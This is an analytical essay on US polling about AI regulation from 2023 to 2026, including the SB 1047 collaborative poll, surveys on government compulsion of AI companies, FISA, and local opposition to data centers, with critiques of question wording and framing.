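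The size of the shift also depends on the measure. Opposition rose by eight points and support fell by nine, so net support fell 17 points, from −26 to −43. Strong opposition accounted for nearly all of the rise in opposition, going from 30 to 37 percent, while the share "somewhat" opposed went from 30 to 31 percent. Some people who already disliked the plan probably came to dislike it more.

One-sided facts have this effect because many respondents know little else about the subject, as was the case with ChatGPT in 2023. In an ordinary political debate, the companies would respond to the airline comparison, perhaps by pointing out that it was wrong.

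The finding that 73 percent favored safety rules first has a different weakness. Accountable Tech wrote that 73 percent "agreed" with the statement, as if respondents had simply accepted or rejected it. Pollsters distrust agree-or-disagree questions because some people agree with almost anything, out of politeness or to finish sooner. The campaign group Issue One (2024) used this format in a May 2024 poll of 1,001 registered voters. Respondents read that Congress had passed no laws to protect elections from misuse of generative AI. They then said how far they agreed that Congress should act against AI-generated fakes, so anyone inclined to agree counted in favor of action.

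Data for Progress avoided this problem by offering two statements, but the statements it chose created another. A voter who opposed any public money for AI could choose only the statement against funding AI until safety laws passed. Sixty percent had just opposed the spending, so many of the 73 percent may have been rejecting the money rather than asking for safety tests. A voter who wanted Congress to fund research and write safety rules at the same time had no suitable option.

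Campaigners have a good reply to much of this. They already know that most people have no settled view on AI research budgets, and they want to find out which arguments will persuade them. A senator who supports the roadmap may face an advertisement about lobbying, and campaigners benefit from knowing beforehand how voters would react. Data for Progress also published the answers from before and after respondents saw the argument, so readers can ignore the later ones. But a test that presents only one side's argument predicts how voters react when nobody rebuts it, which is rare in a contested campaign.

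### The jointly written poll on SB 1047

Other pollsters gave respondents both sides of the argument. In February 2024, the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) briefed 3,610 registered voters on AI's benefits and the concerns about it before asking about regulation. A California poll that September went further by giving an opponent of the policy a say in the wording.

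California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safety protocols and undergo audits. Critics had complained that earlier polls on the bill were slanted, so Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, which supported regulation, wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. They surveyed 1,018 likely California voters on September 13 and 14. The first question described the bill's requirements, then gave the opponents' argument that it could concentrate power in the industry and harm open-source AI, followed by the supporters' argument that future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons.

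AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that 62 percent of respondents supported the bill, including 53 percent of Republicans, and 25 percent opposed it. After reading longer arguments, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When respondents saw who was on each side, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the result was 48 to 33 percent in the supporters' favor, with 19 percent unsure.

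The supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15 as voters heard more of the debate. Part of the drop may come from the change in wording, since agreeing more with one side's arguments is not quite the same as supporting a bill. The opening question put the supporters' case last, which may also have helped them a little. The bill still led after voters heard its opponents' case, in words one of the opponents had helped to write. That is stronger evidence of support for safety requirements than the 73 percent in the roadmap survey, although the number is lower and comes from a single, mostly Democratic state.

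Accountable Tech had campaigned for SB 1047 alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it later that month.

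## Military access, surveillance and data centers: the surveys of 2025 and 2026

After Newsom's veto, the main dispute over AI regulation moved to Washington, where Republicans in Congress tried during 2025 to stop the states from regulating AI. *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, a late-2025 list of polls from the consumer group Public Citizen, includes a May 2025 poll in which nearly three in five likely voters, including half of Republicans, opposed a moratorium on state AI rules.

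Demand Progress led a coalition of more than 250 groups against the ban on state laws. In November the group polled 2,257 likely voters through another firm, Tavern Research. Demand Progress (2025) reported that 70 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose the ban.

No Data for Progress survey on AI has been found from the second half of 2024, from 2025 or from the months since August 2026, though the firm may have run some. Public Citizen's list includes only one of the firm's surveys, the deepfake survey of February 2024. It omits those from 2023 and June 2024, so a survey's absence from the list is weak evidence that the firm didn't run it.

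### Compelling AI companies to help the government

From March 6 to 8, 2026, Data for Progress surveyed 1,251 likely voters about a dispute between the federal government and AI companies, and Demand Progress published the tables. Data for Progress (2026) told respondents that the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) said it needed unrestricted access to AI technology to keep its advantage over countries like China and Russia. Some companies had objected to their technology being used in weapons that can "select and kill targets without human approval".

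A separate question covered domestic surveillance. The government said it needed AI to identify national security threats, while some companies did not want to provide technology that could analyze Americans' location tracking, web browsing and phone records. Data for Progress did not name the companies in either question.

After each description, respondents agreed or disagreed that the government should be able to compel AI companies to provide unrestricted access for that purpose.

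| Group | Military operations: agree | Military operations: disagree | Citizens' personal data: agree | Citizens' personal data: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 39% | 53% | 29% | 66% |
| Democrats | 27% | 67% | 23% | 74% |
| Independents | 27% | 62% | 17% | 76% |
| Republicans | 55% | 36% | 40% | 52% |
| Men | 44% | 50% | 33% | 62% |
| Women | 33% | 56% | 24% | 68% |
| Under 45 | 39% | 53% | 37% | 58% |
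| 45 and over | 38% | 53% | 25% | 69% |

Republicans supported compulsion for the military by 19 points and opposed it for personal data by 12. The sample included about 500 Republicans, so each gap has a margin of error of roughly eight points and is unlikely to be due to chance. At least 15 percent of Republicans must have accepted compulsion for the military but not for personal data. The power was the same in both questions, so they were probably reacting to its purpose, or to the mention of China and Russia, which appeared only in the military question.

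Views on military access did not differ by age. On personal data, voters under 45 were 12 points more willing than older voters to let the government compel the companies, although most of the younger voters still opposed it.

These questions were more balanced than those in the 2024 roadmap survey, because respondents read both the government's reason and the companies' objection before answering. The agree-or-disagree format tends to inflate agreement, which worked against the result Demand Progress would have wanted. But the objection came last and mentioned killing, and "compel" and "unrestricted" are strong words. A voter who would let the Pentagon demand AI for logistics but not for autonomous weapons had to reject the whole statement. The 53 percent therefore opposed unlimited access, and some of them might accept access with limits.

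In the earlier surveys with Accountable Tech and Friends of the Earth, respondents wanted the government to impose rules on AI companies. In March 2026, the companies were resisting pressure from the government, and most voters sided with them. These positions are compatible, because someone can want the state to restrain companies without wanting it to commandeer their products. But in another Data for Progress poll in March 2026, more people disapproved of AI companies than approved of them.

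### Data brokers and the surveillance law

The survey's last question concerned the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Section 702 of that law lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages to and from Americans, without individual warrants. In April 2024 Congress had renewed the section for only two years, so it had to decide again in the spring of 2026. Some members wanted to use the renewal to require a court order before the government could buy Americans' personal information from data brokers, companies that collect and sell such information.

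The law is relevant to the dispute over AI because an agency that can buy location records for millions of people still has to analyze them, and AI makes that much cheaper. The companies were trying to restrict this analysis, and Congress could restrict the purchase of the data itself.

Twelve percent of voters wanted Congress to renew FISA without changes, 37 percent wanted it renewed only with restrictions on buying personal data, 37 percent wanted no renewal, and 13 percent did not know. Among Republicans, 17 percent wanted renewal without changes, 41 percent wanted the restrictions, and 26 percent wanted no renewal.

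A campaigner could accurately cite the 74 percent who rejected renewal without changes, and a defender of the law could as accurately cite the 49 percent who would renew it in some form, against 37 percent who would not. The survey did not include a separate yes-or-no question on the restrictions, which are the obvious compromise.

The wording was also imprecise. Data for Progress asked about renewing "FISA", although most of the act is permanent, including the parts that require court orders for spying inside the United States. Some of the 37 percent who opposed renewal may have thought that letting it lapse would end the whole law. They had also just answered two questions about the government forcing companies to hand over powerful technology, which may have made them warier of surveillance.

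### Who voters blame for their electricity bills

In 2023 Data for Progress asked about AI's energy use in terms of emissions and public reporting. By March 2026 the concern had shifted to household bills. Large technology companies had just signed a nonbinding pledge at the White House not to pass the cost of powering their data centers on to consumers. Two weeks later Data for Progress and Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic think tank, released a poll of 1,149 people. Groundwork presented the results as a rejection of Trump's reliance on corporations "to do the right thing".

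Two-thirds of respondents said their electricity payments had risen in the past year, and nearly a quarter said they had risen "a lot". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows Most in US Know Corporate Greed Is to Blame* reported that 60 percent blamed higher prices on the energy demand of large commercial users such as AI data centers. The same share blamed the pay of utility executives, and 63 percent blamed the profits of utilities and their investors.

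Respondents could evidently blame several causes at once, and data centers did not stand out among them. Data centers tied with executive pay, which suggests that many respondents were expressing anger at everyone who makes money from electricity and had no particular view of what drives its price. Some evidence does link data centers to higher prices. Common Dreams cited increases of up to 16 percent between 2024 and 2025 in states where they are concentrated, but other factors also affect prices there.

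The remedy respondents preferred fits their anger better than it fits the diagnosis that data centers raise prices by using so much power. Building more power plants and lines would be an obvious response to that problem, but only 35 percent chose more energy infrastructure as the most effective way to cut costs. Sixty-one percent chose "cracking down on price gouging", a practice few people would defend. Groundwork's chief of policy, Alex Jacquez, also concluded from the poll that "the people believe in public power". Nearly 60 percent did say that the public sector should lead in providing energy, but the statement they supported included an argument for this, that the public sector "doesn't collect profits and can pass on savings".

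The approval ratings are harder to dismiss because the questions presented no arguments. Disapproval exceeded approval by 28 points for cryptocurrency companies, 16 points for AI data centers and 8 points for AI companies. Nearly two-thirds of voters expected new data centers to raise their own energy costs, and voters across the political spectrum opposed new ones in their communities.

### Opposition to local data centers

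Other polls in 2026 put local opposition at between about a third and more than two-thirds of the public. Gallup found the most opposition, and Jones (2026) reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that 48 percent of Americans were strongly opposed. The consultancy Milltown Partners found the least, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), the centrist think tank Third Way and the AI Policy Institute, in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), reported figures in between.

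| Poll | Date in 2026 | Proposal | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | New data centers in the area | 49% |
| Third Way | March | Data centers with rules on repaying communities for water and electricity | 41% |
| Jones (Gallup) | Published in May | An AI data center in the area | About 70% |
| AIPI | June | A data center with no AI-specific rules | 57% |
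| AIPI | June | The same data center with AI safety guardrails | 38% |
| Axios (Milltown Partners) | Published in June | A data center near home | 34% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | New data centers in the area | 61% |

Some of the spread reflects a real change in opinion. Annenberg surveyed about 1,300 people in each of two waves, and opposition to data centers rose 12 points in four months. The margin of error on a change between two samples of that size is about four points. Annenberg also used a probability-based panel, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Although opposition to data centers grew, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent over the same months. The Groundwork poll came before most of the rise in opposition, so its figures on data centers may now be too low.

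Responses also depended heavily on the terms of the proposal. In the AIPI poll, attaching safety guardrails to the data center lowered opposition by 19 points and raised acceptance from 21 to 47 percent. This result helps the institute's cause, just as the electricity poll helped Groundwork's. The institute was more open about uncertainty than Data for Progress usually is. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters, although the standard formula gives 3.1. The difference is probably an allowance for weighting, which Data for Progress does not seem to make.

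In the Milltown poll, 38 percent of respondents would support a data center near their home and 28 percent took neither side, which helps explain why opposition was so low. Only 8 percent of opponents knew of a data center near their home, so few of them had any experience of living near one.

### From local opposition to a national pause

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt data center construction. Sanders's office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill revived the idea behind the 2023 survey, slowing AI down, but gave it a visible, physical target. The House version, which Ocasio-Cortez's office described in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would ban new data centers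 and the expansion of existing ones until Congress passed comprehensive legislation on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects. Demand Progress asked its supporters to sign a petition for the bill under the blunter slogan "End data center construction!"

A pause on data center construction is popular when pollsters ask about it alone. The climate news site Heatmap found that a majority of Americans supported a nationwide halt and were just as likely to support one in their own state. In Oregon, 66 percent of voters supported temporarily blocking construction of AI data centers, including 77 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans, according to the public broadcaster OPB (2026). An even larger share of the same voters, 89 percent, wanted safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful AI models.

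Support is lower when respondents are offered a neutral option. In the Milltown poll, 49 percent supported a moratorium, 16 percent opposed it, 27 percent neither supported nor opposed it, and 8 percent did not know.

Regulation wins instead when voters choose directly between it and a moratorium. In July, the polling company Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters which they preferred, in a survey published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI regulation (ARI, 2026). Fifty-seven percent chose "clear rules", meaning transparency, community input and protection against higher bills. Those rules cover most of what people dislike about data centers, so a moratorium offered them little more. In *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, Chalfant (2026) reported in October that support for statewide moratoriums similarly softened if AI companies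 committed to paying the related electricity costs and reducing the harm to the local environment.

Many voters probably support a pause to get better terms. Their support can still be sincere, because threatening to stop construction is one of the few ways a town can bargain with a company as large as Amazon. But a poll that offers only a pause or no pause counts these voters together with people who want AI development to stop.

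### A bipartisan issue, for now

Republicans oppose data centers more strongly than their views on military access to AI would suggest. In *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, Teirstein and Yoder (2026) report that 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans in Gallup's poll opposed a local AI data center. They cite other survey data in which 53 percent of conservative Republicans opposed one, compared with 44 percent of moderate Republicans. The parties' reasons differ somewhat, with Republican officials tending to complain about tax breaks and strain on the power grid, and Democrats about the environment and the use of resources.

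This agreement may not last. Alex Beauchamp of Food and Water Watch, a group that has campaigned for a moratorium in New York, compared it to the early opposition to fracking. Beauchamp said many Republicans in New York were "up in arms" about fracking at first, but the issue slowly became partisan. The gas industry and Republican officials recast the campaign against fracking as an environmentalist attack on energy and jobs. Data centers could also become a partisan issue if Republican voters come to associate a pause mainly with Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez.

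In the November 2026 elections, the side favoring restrictions won 46 of 47 local votes on data centers. Merino (2026), in *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash*, counted 41 measures in eight states before the election, so the two totals probably cover different sets of votes. The result is a useful check on the polls because it does not depend on a web panel or a likely-voter model.

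The places that voted were not typical, however, because measures tend to reach the ballot where a company wants to build or where opponents have already organized. These voters also did not have to weigh the national consequences. A county that keeps a data center out can expect the company to build it elsewhere in the country, which a national pause would prevent. Even people who want AI to advance quickly can therefore vote for a local ban without giving up much.
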